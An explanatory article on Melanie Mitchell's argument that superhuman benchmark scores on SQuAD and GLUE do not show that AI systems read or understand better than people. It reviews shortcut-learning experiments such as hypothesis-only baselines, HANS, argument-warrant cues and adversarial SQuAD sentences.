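# Melanie Mitchell's shortcut-learning objection to claims that AI reads better than humans

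## What did Mitchell object to, and what is her argument?

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who writes about what AI systems can and cannot do. Her shortcut-learning objection is to the claim, which spread from 2018 onward, that AI systems read, or understand language, better than people. The claim was based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. On several benchmarks of reading and language understanding, the best systems had outscored the people who did the same items. Mitchell accepts the scores but objects to what journalists, companies and some experts concluded from them. She argues that the tests cover much less than their names suggest, and that a system can pass many of them by using statistical patterns that have little to do with reading.

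### The two tests

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, tests whether a system can find answers in a text. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for small payments) read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write 107,785 questions about them and highlight the answers. For example, one paragraph about the weather describes precipitation that "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The answer is always a stretch of the paragraph, so a system only has to mark where it begins and ends rather than compose an answer.

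SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a human answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. If *p* is the share of the system's words that also occur in the human answer, and *r* is the share of the human answer's words that also occur in the system's answer, then F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). If the human answer is "gravity", a system that answers "under gravity" scores 0 on exact match, but it has *p* = 1/2 and *r* = 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The F1 for the whole test is the average over all questions.

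Crowd workers also produced the human score. At least two more of them answered each test question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, and Rajpurkar and colleagues marked the second answer to each question against the others. On the first release, this gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and most mismatches involved inessential words at the edges of an answer. For version 1.1, on which machines later set their records, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304% exact match and 91.221% F1.

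The second benchmark, General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), is broader. It combines nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether two questions mean the same thing. Several of the tasks are forms of natural language inference (NLI), in which a system must decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, "President Trump landed in Iraq for the start of a seven-day visit" entails "President Trump is on an overseas visit". The largest NLI task in GLUE is MultiNLI, with 393,000 training pairs. Most tasks use accuracy, the percentage of correct labels, and the GLUE score is the plain average over the nine tasks.

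GLUE's makers wanted the test to encourage models with "understanding beyond the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs", which is roughly what Mitchell doubts a GLUE score can establish.

GLUE had no human score until Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then had five workers label each of up to 500 test items. The majority vote scored 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate of what people can do. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) disputes whether such baselines can support the word "superhuman".

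### How machines passed the human scores

In January 2018, Alibaba scored 82.44 on SQuAD and Microsoft scored 82.650, beating the human score of 82.304 by 0.14 and 0.35 of a percentage point. Both companies claimed to be first, Microsoft with its R-NET system. Fortune ran the Bloomberg report of these figures as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The companies described the results in similar terms. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, specifies that the record was for exact match, then quotes the company's chief language scientist, Luo Si, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

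CNN ran the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which Mitchell later cited. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, rejected the claim within two weeks. Its article *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quotes one of SQuAD's creators as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder", and points out that a system can answer every question with a single cut and paste.

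GLUE took only slightly longer to beat. When it launched in April 2018, the best system scored 69 (Nangia and Bowman give 70.0). OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June, and Google's BERT, introduced in October, scored 80.5.

BERT's training has two stages, and the second matters for Mitchell's argument. In the first, pretraining, the network receives a huge amount of ordinary text with some words hidden and learns to predict them from the words on either side. Given "George Bush was ___ in Connecticut in 1946", it should predict "born". This stage requires no hand-labelled data. In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers train the same network further on labelled examples of one task, such as MultiNLI's sentence pairs. The network learns what the labels mean from these examples, but it can also pick up quirks of the dataset. The computational linguist Anna Rogers told Quanta Magazine that a fine-tuned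 BERT models a specific task, "or even a specific data set for that task".

By early July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, above the human score of 87.1, and by October five systems had beaten the human score. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that the July leader beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. They also give results for GLUE's separate diagnostic set of expert-written NLI pairs, which did not count toward the score. Systems reached 0.42 on this set, using a correlation measure where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect, while human experts averaged 0.80. These experts were language researchers, however, whereas the human score on the main benchmark came from crowd workers.

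SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight tasks that its makers chose because existing systems did poorly on them. In one, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the system must choose whether the likelier cause is that the sun was rising or that someone cut the grass. Machines caught up with humans on SuperGLUE too, which Mitchell discussed in 2022.

### What a shortcut is

Mitchell takes the term "shortcut learning" from research on neural networks in general, most of it about images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world scenarios. A decision rule here is whatever relation between input and output the network has learned.

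Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these pictures sorts new ones with the same placement very well, but when the researchers move the shapes to other positions, its accuracy drops to random guessing. The network had learned to sort by position instead of shape, which worked in training because both predicted the label equally well.

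Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into classes, each inside the one before:

1. Rules that fit the training data. Some of these fail on any new picture, because they depend on accidents of the particular examples.
2. Rules that also pass a test drawn from the same source as the training data. For the stars and moons, these include going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels (the moons are smaller).
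3. Rules that also hold when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Here only shape survives.

We can call these classes *T*, *S* and *C*, where *C* ⊂ *S* ⊂ *T*. A shortcut is any rule in *S* that is not in *C*. Benchmark builders usually collect one pool of items and split it at random into training and test portions. Such a test can only establish that a rule belongs to *S*. Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD this way, with 80% of the articles for training and 10% for the final test. MultiNLI is a partial exception, since some of its test items come from kinds of text missing from its training set. But crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for those items too, and their writing habits can carry over from one kind of text to another.

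Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should never attribute to high-level abilities what shortcut learning can adequately explain, a rule they adapt from a principle in animal psychology. They add that the rule does not mean neural networks are unable to acquire high-level abilities. Performing well on a dataset is not the same as having an ability, so it takes further tests to show that a network has the ability.

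### The argument in three texts

Mitchell's main statement of her objection is in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), an essay on four fallacies that she believes make people overconfident about AI. The relevant fallacy is the third, "the lure of wishful mnemonics". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what still has to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implemented some part of understanding.

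Mitchell extends this from programs to tests. When researchers call a benchmark "General Language Understanding Evaluation" (GLUE) or "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and a machine gets the top score, the name easily leads to headlines about machines understanding or reading better than humans. If GLUE had been called "Benchmark G0034", very few people would have found a score of 88.4 newsworthy. She also objects that these benchmarks test "only very limited versions" of the abilities in their names, and that many of them allow machines to learn shortcuts, which she describes as statistical correlations that produce high performance without the skill the test was meant to measure.

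Mitchell cites Geirhos and colleagues and a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues on shortcut learning in general. She also cites a 2020 paper by Tal Linzen and 2019 experiments by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen on shortcuts in language benchmarks. In those experiments, BERT was trained on MultiNLI and then failed on sentence pairs designed to defeat simple word-matching rules.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) extends the argument to much larger systems. By then, Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), often equalled or surpassed people on the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks. Mitchell and David Krakauer observe that the names of these tests imply that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well on them. They reply "Not necessarily" and give an example. In one benchmark, the system reads an argument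 that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then has to choose whether the argument fits with the statement that grand theft auto is a felony or the statement that it is not. BERT came close to human performance on such items. Other researchers noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the dataset to remove this clue, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

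Geirhos, Lapuschkin and McCoy are cited again here, and Gururangan is cited for the first time. Gururangan's group found in 2018 that a classifier could often pick the right natural language inference (NLI) label without seeing the premise.

Mitchell and Krakauer also make a new, more speculative argument. They write that models of PaLM's size can encode correlations that no person would notice, so *any* such test might contain enough of them to allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. They do not claim to have shown this. If it is true, no score on such a test can settle whether a system has humanlike understanding, however carefully the test's makers clean the data, and the evidence has to come from studying how the system reaches its answers.

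They also wonder whether "shortcut" will remain the right word if huge systems of correlations one day produce abilities equivalent to human understanding. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, it would not if those correlations kept working when conditions changed. Mitchell's 2021 description is looser, since she speaks of machines that produce correct answers "sometimes for the wrong reasons", and a wrong reason could in principle always lead to the correct answer.

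The third text is a reply to a news story. In April 2024 the journal *Nature* reported, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, reading comprehension among them. Mitchell answered on her blog with *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, in which she repeats what she calls a mantra: surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as surpassing them at the ability. She gives four reasons why scores can mislead:

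1. Data contamination. The questions and answers may have been in the system's training data, and where a company does not disclose that data, outsiders cannot check.
2. Over-reliance on training data. Even without the test items themselves, the system may have seen similar ones and may reuse their patterns where a person would reason more abstractly.
3. Shortcut learning. Her example is a system that classified photographs of skin cancers partly by whether there was a ruler in the picture, since harmless growths had fewer rulers beside them.
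4. Test validity. A person's score may go along with performance in the real world when a machine's does not.

By 2024, Mitchell's objection included four reasons a benchmark can mislead, and shortcuts were only one of them. Cleaning a dataset to remove shortcuts is therefore not enough to answer her objection, since the benchmark could still mislead for any of the other three reasons.

### The argument step by step

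Put together from the three texts, the argument runs like this:

1. Headlines infer from a score above the human baseline that machines are better than people at a general ability, such as reading.
2. The benchmarks test only very limited versions of the abilities in their names.
3. Many of the benchmarks allow shortcuts, so a system can score well without having even the limited skill.
4. A score by itself does not reveal whether the system used a shortcut.
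5. Therefore a score above the human baseline does not establish that a system has the general ability, still less that it has more of it than people do.

Premise 2 alone is enough to show that the headline is unsupported. Someone could answer every SQuAD question without shortcuts and still be a poor reader of novels or contracts, because SQuAD contains neither. Premises 3 and 4 cast doubt on whether the machine has even the skill of answering questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. Premise 4 is Geirhos and colleagues' point, which Mitchell relies on more than she states.

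People accept similar tests for schoolchildren, but Mitchell and Krakauer argue that tests designed for humans rest on assumptions about human cognition. A child who can answer the questions can usually do other things as well, while someone has to check whether a machine can.

Premise 3 claims only that "many" tests "allow" shortcuts, not that a particular system used them. It takes more evidence to show that BERT used a shortcut on a given benchmark, and still more to show that shortcuts account for its whole score. Mitchell is not always this restrained. In her December 2021 column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, she makes a claim about the systems themselves, writing that neural networks "often use statistical shortcuts" to do well on popular language benchmarks. Her example is "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster". A model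 has to work out what "it" refers to, and can answer correctly just because "sports car" and "fast" tend to occur together. Even there she wrote "often" rather than "always", and by 2024 she was writing "in some cases".

GLUE's makers could accept the argument in this form. Samuel Bowman, who led the work on GLUE, told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that there were "lots of shortcuts" in it for a model to pick up. He also thought that BERT had "really learned something substantial about language", and the five steps don't rule that out.

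Mitchell also holds a stronger view. In the 2021 essay she denies that deep-learning systems understand their data, "at least not in the human sense" of the word, and adds that AI remains far from matching general human abilities. This view does not follow from the five steps, since a test that fails to prove comprehension does not prove its absence. She bases her denial of understanding on different evidence, namely that these systems make unhumanlike errors and that small changes to the input, which a person would not notice or would ignore, can easily cause them to make mistakes.

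## Which experiments showed that shortcuts could earn high scores?

Mitchell bases her claim that many benchmarks allow shortcuts on other researchers' experiments, most of them from 2017 to 2019. These researchers used two main methods. One was to delete part of every test item, making the task impossible to do properly, and see how well a system still scored. The other was to write or alter items so that a suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer.

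### Labels without premises

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the first method on two NLI datasets: MultiNLI and the older Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which is not part of GLUE. They trained fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that looks only at which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur, on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Always guessing that label scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets.

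The clues came from the way people wrote the datasets. For each premise, a crowd worker had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers used rules of thumb to do this quickly. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailed sentence, the worker made the details vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose that the premise doesn't mention: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For the contradiction, the worker used a negation: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

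Thousands of workers' sentences show the same habits. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, "tall", "sad" and "favorite" to neutral, and "nobody", "no" and "never" to contradiction. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so "sleeping" also points to contradiction, because it rules out almost anything a person in a caption might be doing. So does "cat", probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. SNLI's instructions may have reinforced these habits. They showed workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral one in which puppies run "to catch a stick".

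Each of these words is fairly rare, so the classifier had to combine many small clues to score 67%.

Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much such clues had raised the scores of NLI systems that get both sentences. They labelled the test items that fastText got right "Easy" and the rest "Hard", and retrained three leading systems. The best of these, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI's first test set, it scored 87.6% on the Easy items and 64.1% on the Hard ones. These gaps suggest that the clues had raised the overall scores a lot. But a system that used only fastText's clues would get nearly every Hard item wrong, and DIIN got almost three quarters of them right on SNLI, so it was also using the premise.

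Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check at about the same time on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of fastText. The network beat guessing on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, beating the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a system that also used the premises. The largest gains over guessing were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two of the ten for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label.

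Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A BERT classifier given only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a longer version of the study, adds that a simple classifier needed only ten words to score above 60% on each model's data. Dataset builders can avoid such clues, though. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, two language models given only the hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

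### HANS: sentence pairs that defeat word matching

A system that gets both sentences can take shortcuts of another kind, by comparing their words without working out what they mean. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI had learned three such rules:

1. Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
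2. Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
3. Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, and all three work well on MultiNLI. In the training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. Even the exceptions may not teach a system much, because it could handle many of them by learning a separate shortcut about negation. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care".

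McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The rules give the right answer on only half of the pairs. Each pair is labeled either entailment or non-entailment, so guessing also scores 50%. McCoy's team trained four systems on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. The systems were DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; SPINN, which works from a diagram of the sentence's grammar; and the smaller version of BERT.

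| System | MultiNLI test | HANS, rules right | HANS, overlap rule wrong | HANS, subsequence rule wrong | HANS, constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below 50% are more informative than scores near 50%, which a system could get by guessing. These systems answered "entailment" nearly every time, as the rules predict. BERT did somewhat better than the others on the overlap items, but it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

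HANS sentences are odd and might have confused people too. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to crowd workers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The 76% average covers only the 95 workers who got all ten control questions right and excludes the 105 who did not. Crowd workers had scored 92% on MultiNLI examples in Nangia and Bowman's study, so HANS is harder for people as well. But the HANS workers were right on 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the others, so the three rules do not explain their mistakes.

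McCoy and colleagues also retrained all four systems after adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training data, which increased it by about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after). DA still did badly on the overlap items because it cannot take word order into account.

BERT might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also retrained it with some templates left out of the added data. BERT scored 100% on subject–object swaps even when the added data contained none. But when they left out passives that do entail the hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", its score on these fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained many passives that did not entail the hypothesis, and BERT had probably learned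 a new shortcut, which was to answer "non-entailment" to any passive. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT originally failed largely because MultiNLI contains too few counterexamples, rather than because of limits on what BERT can represent.

### Arguments with balanced cue words

Mitchell and Krakauer take their item about felons and voting from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which is not part of GLUE or SQuAD. The experiment they describe appears in Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019).

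Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is an assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim. To choose the correct warrant, a person needs to know that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly.

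BERT's best score in 20 training runs was 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Calling this "near-human" is generous, since its median score was 71% and people with training averaged 91%.

Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the correct answer, and the strongest predictor was "not". In 64% of the items, "not" appears in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. A system that chose the warrant with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would be right on 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57% of the dataset. That is better than chance but far below BERT's 77%, so BERT must have been using something else as well.

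Niven and Kao therefore trained BERT on incomplete items. With only the two warrants, and no argument to match them to, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add the gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. This sum is rough, because it uses only the best runs and assumes that the two gains don't overlap.

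Their second test is more convincing. They added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, so the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each pair of warrants appears twice, with the same reason but opposite answers, so any rule that ignores the claim will pick the same warrant both times and be right exactly once. On this version, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

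Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their conclusion concerns what BERT learned from this dataset, which has only 1,210 training items.

### Evidence from SQuAD

Unlike the experiments described so far, Jia and Liang's (2017) used SQuAD, the test behind the 2018 headlines. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they tested systems by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The added sentence is irrelevant to the question, but a system called BiDAF changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

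A program wrote most of these sentences. It replaced names and numbers in the question with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, made up an answer of the same type as the true one, and combined the two into a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

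When Jia and Liang added a sentence to each passage, the average F1 (the overlap between the given and the correct answer) of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst case, because they tried up to five sentences per question and counted the one that lowered the score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the average was 46.6. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 in the worst case and to 89.2 with a random sentence. In the four systems that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, as one would expect if the systems were looking for words that matched the question.

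Retraining helped less here than it did with HANS. After training on paragraphs with added sentences, BiDAF scored 70.4 on the altered test, up from 34.8. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, and the retrained system scored only 39.2. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and the false answers it had seen in training.

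Jia and Liang presented this work in September 2017, four months before Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score on SQuAD. The best system they tested had an F1 of 81.1, about ten points below the human score. Some later accounts cite the work as evidence about newer models. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, say that BERT and similar models have beaten humans on SQuAD but are brittle, and cite Jia and Liang, who tested none of those models. Jia and Liang's experiment shows that systems could do fairly well on SQuAD by matching words, but not that the systems that later set the records did so.

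In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and BiDAF on questions made from SQuAD. One shortcut they studied is question-word matching, in which a system uses only the type of answer that the question word calls for. Asked "When did the Scholastic journal come out?", a system can pick out "September 1876" because it is the only date in the passage. It doesn't have to recognise that saying the magazine had "begun" in 1876 means it came out then.

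Lai and colleagues made two versions of each question. In one example, the passage in the harder version says that *Forbes* rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, and also mentions someone called Lisa. The question is "Who was named the most influential music girl?", a clumsy paraphrase produced by machine translation into other languages and back. A system has to match the two descriptions to choose between the names. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a system can find the answer just by looking for a person's name.

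Lai and colleagues trained the systems on different mixtures of the shortcut and harder versions of the questions, then tested them on the harder version. BiDAF's F1 fell from 69% when the training data contained no shortcut questions to 55% when they made up 90% of it. BERT's score fell too. Both systems also learned the shortcut early in training. BERT took 250 training steps to reach 90% on the shortcut questions and 350 steps to reach 90% on the harder ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, too few errors remain to push the system toward a better method.

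The researchers chose the mixtures themselves, so their results do not show how many of SQuAD's own questions have a shortcut. Other studies give some indication. Ho and colleagues describe one from 2018 in which BiDAF could find answers from just the first few words of a question. In another, from 2020, researchers trained systems only on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the paragraph. The systems then did much worse on ordinary SQuAD questions.

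## Do the experiments show that the systems did not comprehend?

If a classifier can pick the right NLI label from the hypothesis alone, the dataset contains a shortcut, but BERT, which gets both sentences, may not have taken it. Even if BERT did take it, the reason could be that its training examples never required anything better. Showing that a shortcut was available is therefore not enough to conclude that the systems did not comprehend.

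### Did the systems use the clues?

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the systems to a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaway clues. A person who sees only part of each example has to rely on the clues, but one who sees all of it may still learn to do the task properly.

To find out which had happened, Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on SNLI. They took test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had got right, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox through a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment.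 A system that used only the hypothesis would still give the old label, which is now wrong.

RoBERTa got 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right on average, down from 91% on the ordinary test. It scored 90% where a contradiction had been changed to an entailment, but only 42% where a neutral item had been changed to one. So it was using the premise much of the time, but did worse when the clues suggested the wrong answer. Srikanth and Rudinger claim no more than this. They say that real inference requires using the whole input, but not that using it is sufficient.

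They also checked that the rewriting had not introduced new giveaway words. A word-counting classifier that saw both sentences scored only 16% on the rewritten items. But this kind of classifier cannot detect whether the two sentences share words, so RoBERTa could still have been using the overlap rule found with HANS.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a larger and less favourable test. They took items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another item chosen at random. The new premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the model should have changed its answer to neutral. On MultiNLI, the larger version of BERT changed its answer only 64% of the time, and the other models did so between 47% and 82% of the time.

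The results were very different on other datasets. On RTE, a smaller NLI task in GLUE, every model that had learned the task changed its answer at least 97% of the time. SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the paragraph, is full of clues. Elazar and colleagues trained models on its questions paired with unrelated passages into which they had inserted the answers, and these models scored up to 98.5%. Yet models trained on the normal data also changed their answers at least 97% of the time when given the wrong passage. A high partial-input score is therefore a poor guide to how a system given the full input behaves.

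Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a low partial-input score is a poor guide to whether a dataset is clean. They first built an artificial dataset with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the two words together reveal the label, so a system that sees both sentences can score 100% without any inference, while a partial-input classifier, which sees only one sentence, can only guess.

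Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in SNLI. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When they added a single word from the premise, its last noun, the score rose to 74.6%, so the classifier had solved 15% of the items it previously got wrong. For example, without seeing the rest of the premise, it now labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction because the premise ended in "camera", and children near a camera tend to be smiling in the training data.

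Systems did much better on Gururangan's Easy items than on the Hard ones, but items with obvious clues may also be easier to solve without using the clues, so the gap doesn't show exactly how far the systems relied on them. Some Hard items also contain clues, so a good score on those items doesn't prove inference.

HANS is stronger evidence, because BERT nearly always gave the answer that word matching predicts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on AI judges, describes the usual way to find out whether a model uses a cue, which is to test it on new examples where the cue no longer points to the right answer. By that standard, BERT did use word overlap after training on MultiNLI. The random premises don't count against this, because two unrelated sentences share few words and a word-matching system would pass that test easily, as Elazar and colleagues themselves point out. Similarly,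 the good results on SQuAD 2.0 show that the models used the passage, but they could have used it only to look for matching words.

### Was the training data at fault?

McCoy and colleagues corrected most of BERT's failures on HANS by adding examples to its training data. Elazar and colleagues had similar success with random premises when they retrained T5-large, a Google model, on MultiNLI with mismatched pairs added and labelled neutral. The retraining raised the share of mismatched test pairs on which the model changed its answer from 71.5% to 99.7%.

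These results are evidence against the idea that such networks can't do better than the shortcut. They don't prove that the retrained networks learned to infer, since T5-large could have just learned to answer "neutral" whenever the two sentences were about different subjects. In any case, the headlines were about particular trained systems, and a version of BERT that could have learned to use word order but didn't still mixes up who paid whom.

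The retraining results also support Mitchell on what a benchmark can detect, because nobody could have told the faulty systems from the repaired ones by their MultiNLI scores. T5-large scored 89.3% both before and after the repair, and BERT's score barely changed when McCoy's group retrained it.

A score can rise while the fault gets worse. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, between zero and nine solved MultiNLI examples in its prompt. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the share of mismatched pairs on which it changed its answer fell from 93% to 62%.

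One GLUE task, WNLI, looks like a direct test of what BERT could do without shortcuts. It consists of sentence pairs made from pronoun puzzles, which experts wrote so that no simple statistical cue would reveal the answer. Nangia and Bowman report that in 2019 people scored 95.9% on it, while BERT scored 65.1%, no better than always giving the most common answer. But a lack of training data may explain BERT's score just as well as the lack of cues does. WNLI has only 634 training pairs, and BERT also did badly on other small datasets. It scored about 87% on MultiNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, but 70% on RTE, which has 2,500, although people found the two about equally easy.

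### Performance and competence

Psychologists often have to decide what they can infer from a failure by a mind unlike an adult human's. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A person who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface.

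Firestone advises removing whatever might be interfering with performance and testing again. Some image-recognition networks confidently give certain patterns of noise seemingly absurd labels, such as "crossword puzzle". But the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who have to choose from such labels agree with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Other failures remain even after such adjustments. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking, but he still did not learn its grammar. Firestone thinks a group of image networks failed in this way when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

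Most of his cases are about vision, but the same questions apply to HANS. BERT and the human volunteers got the same sentences, and BERT's errors can't be blamed on limits of vision or memory. However, BERT had learned what the label "entailment" meant from MultiNLI, where it almost always went with overlapping words, so it may have been doing a slightly different task from the one McCoy and colleagues had in mind. Retraining should remove that obstacle, and after it BERT did well on most of HANS. Its first result is therefore better evidence about what it had learned from MultiNLI than about what a network of its kind could learn.

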